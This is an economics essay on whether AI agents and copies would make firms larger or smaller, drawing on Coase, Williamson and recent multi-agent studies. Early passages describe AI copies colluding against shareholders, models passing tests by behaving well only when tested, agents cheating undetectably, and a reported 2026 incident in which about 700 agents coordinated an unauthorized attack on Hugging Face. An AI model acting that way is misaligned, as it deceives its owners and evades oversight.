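Even if every copy in a firm shared one goal, it might not be the owners' goal. In Wei Dai's example, the workers are loyal to the chief executive, who is supposed to act for the shareholders. She can still spend the company's money on her own comfort, and the workers will help her. If an AI also takes over her job, Patel expects an "intensified principal-agent problem", because the AIs that run the company would know everything about it while the shareholders would know no more than they do today.

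Disagreements among managers can protect shareholders. Suppose each of 20 executives has a 10 percent chance of telling the board about a scheme to enrich management. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody tells is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If the executives are copies that always make the same decision, that chance is 90 percent. Hadfield and Koh add that AI agents might find ways to cheat that people cannot detect.

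AI agents have already co-operated against their operator's wishes. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that had found a way to communicate joined an unauthorized attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents ran on more than one model, but Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, identified an internal OpenAI model as the main one involved and attributed roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

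Owners of an AI firm could test a saved version of a model thousands of times before putting it in charge of anything, as Shulman proposed for emulations. This would give them an advantage over today's shareholders, whose boards cannot test human candidates this way. Testing would cost about the same for a thousand copies as for a million, so this part of the agency cost would fall per worker as the firm grew, which would favour large firms. But the tests would not cover everything the copies later learned, and a model that behaved well only during tests would pass them.

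A mistake shared by every copy would also affect the whole firm at once. Suppose any model has a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would wipe out the owners' investment in a firm that runs on it. Investors who divide their money equally among 100 firms, each with an independently developed model, will lose 1 percent on average and almost never more than 5 percent. If they put everything into one firm that runs on one model, their average loss is the same, but they have a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Cautious investors might therefore prefer several firms, even if a single firm were more efficient. They could also insist that a large firm use several models to check one another, but those models might not share a goal.

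## Whether AI copies would still face limits of knowledge and coordination

Even if every copy wants exactly what the owners want, the copies still have to find out what is happening, tell one another about it and act before it changes. Williamson's model of control loss gives an idea of how much this could matter.

In the earlier illustration, a firm lost 10 percent of its output at each layer of management and did best with 100 workers. Nobody has measured how much of such a loss comes from disloyalty and how much from miscommunication. If each caused about half, a firm of loyal copies would lose 5 percent at each layer and do best with 100,000 workers, which is still fewer than Walmart has. If better communication also cut the loss to 3 percent, the best size would rise to a billion. Shared goals alone would therefore not remove the limit on firm size, which would still depend on how well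 the copies communicate.

### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI will favour larger and more centralized firms because it turns local knowledge into data that a firm can move and lets headquarters process more of that data.

Their model extends the property-rights theory. In one of their examples, the managers of a café chain can each invest in learning what their neighbourhood likes to eat. If only the local manager can hold that knowledge, she should also own the café's ovens. Headquarters cannot use the ovens well without her, and owning them leaves her with something of value if she and headquarters fall out, so she invests more. This restates Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the person on the spot as an argument about who should own the assets.

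The case weakens if AI can record what the manager knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to systems that read old paperwork, learn skills from records of people at work, and find patterns that no person could. Once headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the ovens, the best arrangement depends largely on two numbers. The co-ordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more a manager's investment is worth when headquarters directs the cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the value of her investment when she works alone, as a fraction of its value when she works with headquarters.

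Headquarters may own more cafés than it can keep track of. If there are *N* of them and it can process only *K*, and the managers are all alike, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.3, co-ordination would have to make each investment 13.1 times as valuable to reach the threshold if headquarters can process ten cafés, but only about 1.3 times as valuable if it can process all of them. Central ownership may also be better below the threshold, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

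The number of cafés hardly matters by itself. A chain with 1,000 cafés also has a threshold of 1.3 if its headquarters can process all of them, but the threshold is 13 if headquarters can process only 100. In this model, growth favours separate owners only when headquarters' capacity doesn't keep up, and an AI headquarters might keep up by buying more computing power.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retailing. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 a system generated each store's orders automatically, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Walmart's experience shows that moving information to headquarters can centralize decisions, although sales figures are easier to move than most local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI may do badly in rare situations with little data, or with customers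 who have unusual tastes, but they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

### When the local manager is a copy

The α term represents the manager's fallback, which matters only because it gives her a private incentive to invest. A copy that shared the firm's goal would learn the neighbourhood's tastes no matter who owned the ovens. Setting α to zero lowers the threshold to *N*/*K*, which is 10 in the first case and 1 in the second.

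Headquarters' limited capacity to co-ordinate need not limit the firm's size, because headquarters can leave loyal copies alone. Suppose there are 100 cafés, each worth 1 by itself and 1.5 when headquarters co-ordinates it with others, and headquarters can handle only ten. A single owner gets 10 × 1.5 + 90 × 1 = 105, while separate owners get 100 between them, so the firm gains by owning every café even though it directs only ten. Williamson called this selective intervention, and shared goals make it workable.

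Among loyal copies, then, limited knowledge affects who should make a decision but gives little reason for separate ownership. The same is true of distance. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that signals cannot travel faster than light, so a trading program near a stock exchange can react before a distant one, and a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth. But the people who run the control room can still own the rover. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that contracts between machines will remain incomplete, so AI agents may need residual control rights to deal with unforeseen events, though copies with a shared goal would need only permission to act.

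### Whether the copies could become one mind

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines AI copies working more like a single mind than like employees who send one another messages. A central AI would send out specialized copies and then absorb what they had learned. It could do this by reading their summaries, exchanging internal representations with them, or changing its own weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". If he is right, almost no information would be lost at each layer, and the firm would need no chain of command to pass messages along.

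Reading summaries is the easiest of these methods, but a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the 2025 limit at a couple of thousand pages for the models with the largest capacity. If 10,000 copies each wrote a page of notes a day, one day's notes would be about five times that limit. The central AI would have to read something shorter, which might leave out the detail that mattered, such as the new colour of a school's uniform coat. Sharing the reading among several copies would bring back the delay in Radner's model.

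Changing the weights avoids this problem but is harder than copying a file. If one copy trains on contract law and another on engine repair, the training changes many of the same weights in each, and combining the changes may damage both skills. Training a network on new material can also make it worse at what it could do before. The firm would have to test each merged model before relying on it.

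Researchers may solve these problems, and many jobs may require little knowledge beyond what a capable model already has. A person who changes employers often needs only months to learn the details of the new job. But a merged model still has only the knowledge its parts had when they merged. If a copy in Lisbon later learns that a ship is leaving half empty, then before the ship sails it has to tell whichever copy needs the space.

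### Experiments with teams of copies

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies of a model can combine what they know. The data for a computing problem was divided among 2 to 100 agents, all running the same model, and every agent had to give the answer to the whole problem, so none had an obvious reason to withhold its data. The best of the three models tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 61 percent of the time in pairs and 18 percent in groups of 100. On the hardest problems, such as sorting a list scattered among all the agents, its groups of 50 or more never succeeded.

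However, the larger groups also had more data to process. Liu and colleagues separated the two effects by giving all the data to a single agent. These are the success rates, in percent, for the OpenAI model GPT-OSS-120B:

| Size of group | Easiest problems, one agent | Easiest problems, group | Hardest problems, one agent | Hardest problems, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 41.0 |
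| 10 | 76.7 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 18.0 | 26.7 | 0 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |

Much of the decline came from the size of the problem, since a single agent with all the data also did worse as problems grew. But the groups did worse still. On the easiest problems, pairs succeeded 15 percent less often than a single agent given the same data, and groups of 100 succeeded 50 percent less often.

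The agents sent plenty of messages but often used them badly. In 37 percent of the runs that Liu and colleagues analysed, agents answered before they had heard from enough of the others, in one case after contacting only 28 of 100. In 29 percent, agents had all the data but miscalculated. On the hardest problems, groups did worse when one agent emerged as leader, because it had too much to process. An ordinary program can sort a list without error, so a firm would sensibly use one for such work instead of having agents exchange messages. We can therefore learn more from these results about how the models handle scattered information than about how large an AI firm could grow.

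*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares teams of agents with single agents when both can process the same amount of text. The study covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams ranged from 81 percent better than a single agent to 70 percent worse, and the average difference was close to zero.

The best result came from financial analysis under a central co-ordinator, where one agent could study regulation and news while others studied company filings and operations. The worst came from planning in the computer game Minecraft. A single agent could look up a recipe, arrange the materials and make the object in three steps, but teams divided these steps among several agents and used up their budget on messages about the steps.

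Kim and colleagues also reported that agents who worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central co-ordinator. These figures measure the extra work that co-ordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent. No team had more than nine agents, and a formula fitted to the results explained only 37 percent of the variation in combinations not used to fit it. The results are therefore weak evidence about a firm with a million agents.

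Adding agents can reduce accuracy even in small groups. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of agents all running on one model correctly answered 61 percent of a set of algebra questions with two agents, 73 percent with four and 65 percent with eight.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compared teams of up to five copies with groups of linked computers. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the most that such a group can gain. If workers can do a fraction *p* of a job at the same time, *s* workers can finish it at most

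1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast as one. When *p* is 0.9, five workers can be at most 3.6 times as fast, and no number of workers can be more than ten times as fast.

The teams had to complete 20 linked programming tasks. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median speed was 1.36 times that of a single copy. When the copies chose their own tasks, teams were typically slower than a single copy, with a median of 0.88 times its speed. These teams overwrote one another's files and started tasks before finishing the earlier ones they depended on. Their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks. On jobs where most tasks depended on others, even the teams with assigned tasks processed 5.8 times as much text as a single copy on average but were only 1.13 times as fast.

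Amdahl's law limits how quickly a firm can finish one job, but not how many jobs it can do. A firm with a thousand unrelated programs to write can give each one to a different AI copy. As with Becker and Murphy's specialists, the limit applies to a group that shares a task.

In a much larger test, *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) found no significant change in the quality of agents' work when their number increased from 64 to 256. But the tasks were the simplest in the study, with three to five steps each, and another AI model graded the results. About 45 percent of the agents in the largest group chose to do nothing. That may be the right response to a small job, but the test therefore provides little evidence about whether 256 busy agents could work together. A better test of firm size would give larger groups more work, as Liu and colleagues did, but choose work that a sensible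 manager would divide among many people.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

A firm can also use extra copies to check one another's work. This is most useful when their mistakes are independent. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ, the votes of *n* copies carry about as much information as those of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent voters. This never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out, even a thousand voters are worth no more than about ten independent ones.

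A large enough vote among AI copies can correct some kinds of mistakes but not others. Suppose each copy is right 80 percent of the time on ordinary questions, but only 30 percent of the time on the one question in ten that misleads them all. A single copy is then right 75 percent of the time overall. A very large committee will get nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so it can't do better than 90 percent. *Odds Law* shows that this ceiling exists only if some questions make the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right. Otherwise, shared errors only increase the number of votes needed.

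Discussion can make copies more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that after 30 agents debated as a group, their answers were only as varied as those of one or two independent agents. On mathematical problems, the answers of agents that reconsidered alone were about as varied as those of six independent agents. Only mixing different models raised the limit on variety under debate. Most of the models tested were small. Less variety is also not always bad, since agents will agree when they have all found the right answer.

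Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three models to decide how events in betting markets had turned out. Each was right about 82 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 91 percent of the time, but it was right only 83 percent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. Better models may not fix this, because Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models have more errors in common, according to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026).

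Copies of an AI can make the same errors, so a large firm gains less from employing many of them than it would if their errors were independent. For example, suppose a copy at each of 100 shops orders about 10 coats too many or too few. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out and the chain is typically about 100 coats off. If every copy makes the same error, the chain is 1,000 coats off.

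Shared errors do not necessarily favour smaller firms. If 100 separately owned shops all used the same model, their orders would be just as far off in total as if one firm owned them all. Small firms have an advantage only if they use different models or receive different advice, and a large firm can also buy several models. Shared errors are therefore a stronger reason to use more than one model across an economy than to divide it among many owners.

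### A test from outside the firm

If every copy has the same blind spot, asking more copies will not reveal it. Patel reports an argument by the writer Gwern Branwen that any internal planning system needs an outside measure of success, which profit and loss provide in a market economy. Planning inside the firm may be more efficient in the short run, but slower feedback from outside has to correct it. For example, every copy in a clothing chain may agree that customers will want purple coats, but the chain will find out whether they are right only by trying to sell the coats.

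Loyal AI copies that communicated perfectly would still need this test because they could not report a price that nobody had bid, which is the problem Mises raised.

The test also gets weaker as a firm absorbs its rivals. Suppose a firm spends 60 to make each coat, although a better method would cost 40. If a rival discovers that method and sells coats for 50, the firm has to match the price and loses 10 on each coat, so it learns that something is wrong. If the firm has no rivals and can charge 100, it earns 40 on each coat and its accounts look healthy. It can learn from its customers whether they want coats at that price, but not whether it could make them for less.

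The firm could imitate competition by letting its divisions try different methods. Patel suggests giving more capital and computing power to the departments that perform best. Shared goals would help, because no manager would lobby to save a failing method. But someone still has to decide which methods to try and when to abandon them. If copies of one model make all those decisions, they may reject the same good idea in every division. In a market, an owner who disagrees with everyone else can try the idea with his own money.

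Patel expects AI firms to become much larger than today's, but thinks the need for an outside test may prevent a single firm from taking over the whole economy. Firms could grow a great deal within that limit, since a firm with a tenth of the sales in every industry would have rivals in all of them.

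## Whether cheaper markets would offset cheaper management

AI might make firms much cheaper to run without making them any larger. Coase's rule compares the cost of organizing a transaction inside the firm with the cost of using the market, and AI agents could reduce both. In the earlier illustration, each market transaction cost 5 and the firm stopped at 300 internal transactions. The limit depends on which costs AI reduces:

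| What AI does | Market cost | Cost of the *n*th internal transaction | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2 + 0.01*n* | 300 |
| Halves every cost | 2.50 | 1 + 0.005*n* | 300 |
| Halves only the market cost | 2.50 | 2 + 0.01*n* | 50 |
| Halves only the internal costs | 5 | 1 + 0.005*n* | 800 |

If every cost fell by 90 percent, the limit would still be 300. But if the market cost fell by just 10 percent and internal costs stayed the same, the limit would drop to 250.

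Cheaper markets can offset cheaper management in this gradual way only while internal costs still rise with size. If shared goals removed 80 percent of that rise, which lifted the limit to 1,500 in an earlier example, the market cost would have to fall from 5 to 2.60 to bring the limit back to 300. If shared goals removed the whole rise, every internal transaction would cost 2, and a fall in the market cost from 2.01 to 1.99 would move every transaction from a single firm to the market.

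### Agents that buy and sell

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that AI agents could do most of the tasks involved in using a market, from finding prices to monitoring contracts, at very low marginal cost. An agent can collect many quotes at once and keep bargaining for months, because it uses computing time rather than a person's time. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but do not claim that firms will shrink.

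Some of these savings would help firms grow. Shahidi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which job seekers had better outcomes when an AI interviewed them than when a person did. Cheaper interviews make it easier to find employees as well as contractors, so they reduce costs on both sides of Coase's comparison.

Making it easier to apply for jobs can also overwhelm employers with applications. Suppose 1,000 freelancers each apply for five of 500 jobs, so each employer reads an average of ten applications. If agents let every freelancer apply for 100 jobs, each employer receives an average of 200. The employer's total screening cost then falls only if the cost of reading each application drops by more than 95 percent. Sellers may also respond to better-informed buyers by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between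 sellers, but those differences largely remained.

An agent must also know what its user wants, which is harder for some purchases than for others. Someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI stand-ins search an unlimited population for a partner. The stand-ins represent people slightly inaccurately, so if enough characteristics matter, a person does better by meeting just two candidates. By the same reasoning, agents should reduce the cost of buying a standard grade of steel more than that of buying a new product design.

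### The headless firm

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) explains how AI agents might break up large firms. Software engineers call a system headless if its user interface is separate from the part that does the work. In a headless firm, a customer tells one interface what he wants, the request passes through a thin layer of shared technical standards, and competing specialist agents carry it out. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds software for this kind of business, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction.

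The shared standards reduce the number of connections needed. If 100 suppliers' programs each needed a separate link to every other program, one more supplier would add 100 links. Under a common standard, each program connects once. Klein and Wieczorek therefore predict that adding a supplier will cost about the same however many there already are. They also predict that the co-ordination cost per task will stay roughly stable as the number of suppliers grows.

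The second prediction depends on how hard the work is to check. In their model, checking a task that involves *k* suppliers costs

*bk*^γ + *dqk*²

where *b* and *d* set the scale of the two costs. The first term covers checks that the customer can reuse from one task to the next. The second covers checks that the suppliers' work is consistent, and *q* is the share of suppliers for whom this matters. If γ is 0.5, going from four suppliers to 16 doubles the first term but multiplies the second by 16. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect the arrangement to suit research and content production, where people can easily review the results, but not a bank's core ledger, whose entries must all agree. Their formal condition for failure is hard to interpret, because it has *q* growing in proportion to the number of suppliers although *q* is a fraction that cannot exceed 1.

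Neither prediction is about firm size, and a large company could use the same standards to connect its own agents. Klein and Wieczorek accept that AI also reduces costs inside firms. They expect it to produce larger firms where knowledge is stable, as in logistics and manufacturing, and smaller ones where it changes quickly, as in medicine, law and software. In fields where knowledge changes quickly, they argue, a firm that does everything itself has to keep rewriting its tools, while a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients. Specialists can also update their products without waiting for the rest of a large company, and customers can replace a bad specialist more easily than a firm can close a failing department.

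Most of these reasons would be weaker in a firm of loyal copies. Williamson's argument about economies of scale implies that a specialist would still save money by spreading its costs if it merged with another firm. Headquarters could let the unit update its own products, and copies with a shared goal would not defend a failing department. A better reason to keep the specialist separate is that a bank may not want to give its legal questions to a company owned by a rival bank.

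Even in fast-changing fields, Klein and Wieczorek predict a few massive companies that run the shared layer, alongside a great many tiny specialists, with fewer firms in between.

### Data and skills that a firm can reuse

Hadfield and Koh give two reasons why AI might make firms larger. The first is that agents generate training data as they work, and a firm can copy any resulting improvement to all its agents. Suppose every doubling of accumulated experience reduces costs by 10 percent. A firm that has done 16 times as many jobs as its rival has had four more doublings, so its costs are 0.9^4, or about 66 percent, of the rival's.

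That advantage goes to whoever can learn from the data. If a model's developer learned from every customer and sold all of them the same improved model, small customers would benefit as much as large ones. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) reports that the main developers' business terms exclude customer data from training by default. This default favours firms that do a lot of work themselves, although a company that runs the interface can still see which tools people use and where tasks fail.

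The second reason is that skills learned in one industry may be useful in others. Hadfield and Koh describe a sudden jump to a few giant firms, a result from a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh. That jump depends on transferable skills as well as cheaper management.

A simpler example shows why such a change can be abrupt. Suppose merging any two businesses lets them share skills worth 8 but adds 10 to the cost of management. No merger is profitable until the added cost falls below 8, and then every merger is. But if the businesses have no use for each other's skills, the same fall in cost doesn't make any merger profitable. In a real economy, the gains and costs would differ from one merger to the next, so the change would be more gradual.

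The businesses might also share skills without merging. If one licensed its skills to the other, and arranging and enforcing the licence cost 2, they would gain 6 together, compared with 1 from a merger. Many firms already rent AI models, which are one such skill, instead of owning them. Reusable skills therefore favour a larger firm only if sharing them inside it costs less than selling access to them.

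### AI in a knowledge hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI agents to Garicano's theory, in which workers pass difficult problems to experts. In their model, a worker with knowledge *z* can solve a fraction *z* of problems, and answering a question takes a fraction *h* of an expert's time. One expert can therefore support

1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

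workers. If *h* is 0.5, she can support four workers who each solve half their problems, or ten who each solve 80 percent.

AI's effect on how many workers an expert supports depends on the AI's knowledge. If that knowledge matches a pre-AI expert's, every human who remains an expert supports more workers. If it only matches a pre-AI worker's, the most knowledgeable experts support fewer, because they now help AI agents instead of more knowledgeable people. The least knowledgeable of the original experts support more.

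No firm in the model uses AI for both jobs. All the AI agents have the same fixed knowledge, so an agent that cannot solve a problem gains nothing by asking another. Identical copies would therefore have no reason to form a hierarchy of this kind, though an owner could run a million of them side by side, and nothing in the model would make the last more expensive than the first. Copies that had learned different things on the job might benefit from consulting one another, but the model does not include such learning.

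### What agents do not make cheap

Mistakes can be expensive even when computing is almost free. Klein and Wieczorek calculate the cost of an agent's action as its computing cost plus the expected cost of errors. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of making a $1 million mistake on each contract it signs. The expected loss is $1,000 per contract, so reducing the computing cost from $2 to $0.02 barely changes the total. More reliable agents would reduce the expected loss, but firms might also trust them with larger contracts.

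A tiny supplier may be unable to pay for a $1 million mistake, so customers may prefer a large supplier or one with good insurance. Klein and Wieczorek expect some mid-sized firms to survive by accepting legal responsibility for work that agents do. Such firms would need few employees.

Agents that trade with other firms also need someone who can be held liable for their actions. Hadfield and Koh wrote in 2025 that the systems needed to identify and register agents did not yet exist, and that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control. One proposal is to let agents own assets that a court could seize. Agents inside a single firm can work together without these arrangements, which gives firms an advantage over markets until the law changes.

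In *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), Hydari and Muzaffar argue that work will tend to stay inside one organization if its quality is expensive to check or if nobody else can take responsibility for it. For example, an accounting firm could buy software to extract figures from documents but still control the audit evidence and sign the audit itself. They support their argument with illustrations rather than data. The argument also does more to explain which activities a firm will keep than how large the firm will be, since a small accounting firm can sign audits too.

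Buyers may find it hard to keep track of their own rules when they assemble a service from many agents. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for the work that builds up when a company puts its decision rules into instructions for agents instead of its official systems. If 50 employees each told an agent when to approve a refund, the company would later have to find these rules, test them and make them consistent. An integrated supplier could spare its customers this work by keeping the rules in one system.

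Some scarce assets will also remain expensive. In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar give the example of the CT scanner, which EMI developed. General Electric and Siemens were better placed to profit from it because they had factories, hospital sales teams and service networks. Cheaper negotiation would have helped EMI make a deal with them, but it would not have given EMI a service network of its own.

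The company whose agent deals with the customer may hold a similar advantage. Even under open standards, it can rank a supplier lower, send customers elsewhere or copy the supplier's service. OpenAI featured a plugin from the software company Wolfram in 2023 and later ended support for plugins. A supplier that adapts its product to one such agent is in much the same position as the printer who installed a press for one publisher. Hold-up could therefore favour some mergers even if agents made search and negotiation free.

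### What early users of AI show

Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that they have not tested their prediction against data on how firm sizes change over time. They cite some small companies with very large output. The messaging service WhatsApp had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in 2014. The AI image company Midjourney had estimated revenue of $200 million with fewer than 40 employees, or more than $5 million per employee. WhatsApp predates AI agents, however, and became part of a much larger firm. Both companies were also exceptional successes, so they are weak evidence about the size of a typical start-up.

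Evidence about employees' roles is mostly anecdotal. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2024 study of investment banks in which junior analysts became more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that once involved the juniors. In a 2022 survey of merger lawyers, AI took over routine document review, and junior lawyers moved to more complex work, such as dealing with clients. These changes affect who works with whom, but they do not show that firms have removed a layer of management.

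A 2023 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised workers' productivity by 14 percent on average, and by 34 percent for novices. Klein and Wieczorek cite this as evidence that AI helps large firms, because the assistant spreads good practice among employees. But a small firm that rents the same assistant could gain as much, and perhaps more if it has fewer experienced staff to train newcomers.

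Large companies seem to buy AI models more often than they build them. Ide and Talamàs cite a survey of around 100 Fortune 500 companies by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which 94 percent used existing general-purpose models and 6 percent were creating their own specialized ones. The survey shows that firms outsource AI development, but not whether AI leads them to outsource other work. Most of these findings also date from before 2025, when AI agents were less able to work on their own.

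### Fewer employees and the size of the firm

A firm can lose most of its employees without becoming smaller in Coase's sense. The financial technology company Klarna used OpenAI's models to automate more than 700 customer service jobs. A company that automates such jobs with its own computers and software still organizes the work internally, whereas paying another firm to provide its customer service moves the work outside its boundary. Renting a model and directing its work falls between the two.

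Suppose a company with 1,000 employees sells services for $200 million a year and spends $50 million on purchases from other firms. It then automates 900 jobs. The two extreme cases look like this, ignoring the cost of electricity:

| | Employees | Revenue | Purchases from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | $200m | $50m | $150m |
| Runs AI on its own computers | 100 | $200m | $50m | $150m |
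| Pays an outside firm to do the work | 100 | $200m | $110m | $90m |

Headcount falls by 90 percent in both cases, and revenue does not change. Value added, which is revenue minus purchases from other firms, shows that only the last company has handed work to them. The company that runs AI on its own computers would own more assets than before, so researchers who counted only employees would miss most of its size.

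### From human firms to automated ones

Evidence from firms run by people is more useful for predicting the cost of using markets than the cost of management. An automated firm would still have to deal with customers, courts and the owners of scarce assets. But when a firm run by people adopts AI, its managers still have limited time, compete for promotion and may protect their own departments, so its internal costs may fall much less than if it also automated its managers.

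AI could also make firms smaller before it makes them larger. In the example at the start of this section, suppose AI agents first halve the market cost to 2.50, while human managers remain and internal costs stay the same. The limit falls from 300 transactions to 50. Later, AI replaces the managers and cuts internal costs by 75 percent, so the *n*th internal transaction costs 0.50 + 0.0025*n*. If the market cost is still 2.50, the limit rises to 800. A study done between the two stages would correctly find that AI had made firms smaller, but that finding would be a poor basis for predicting the second stage.
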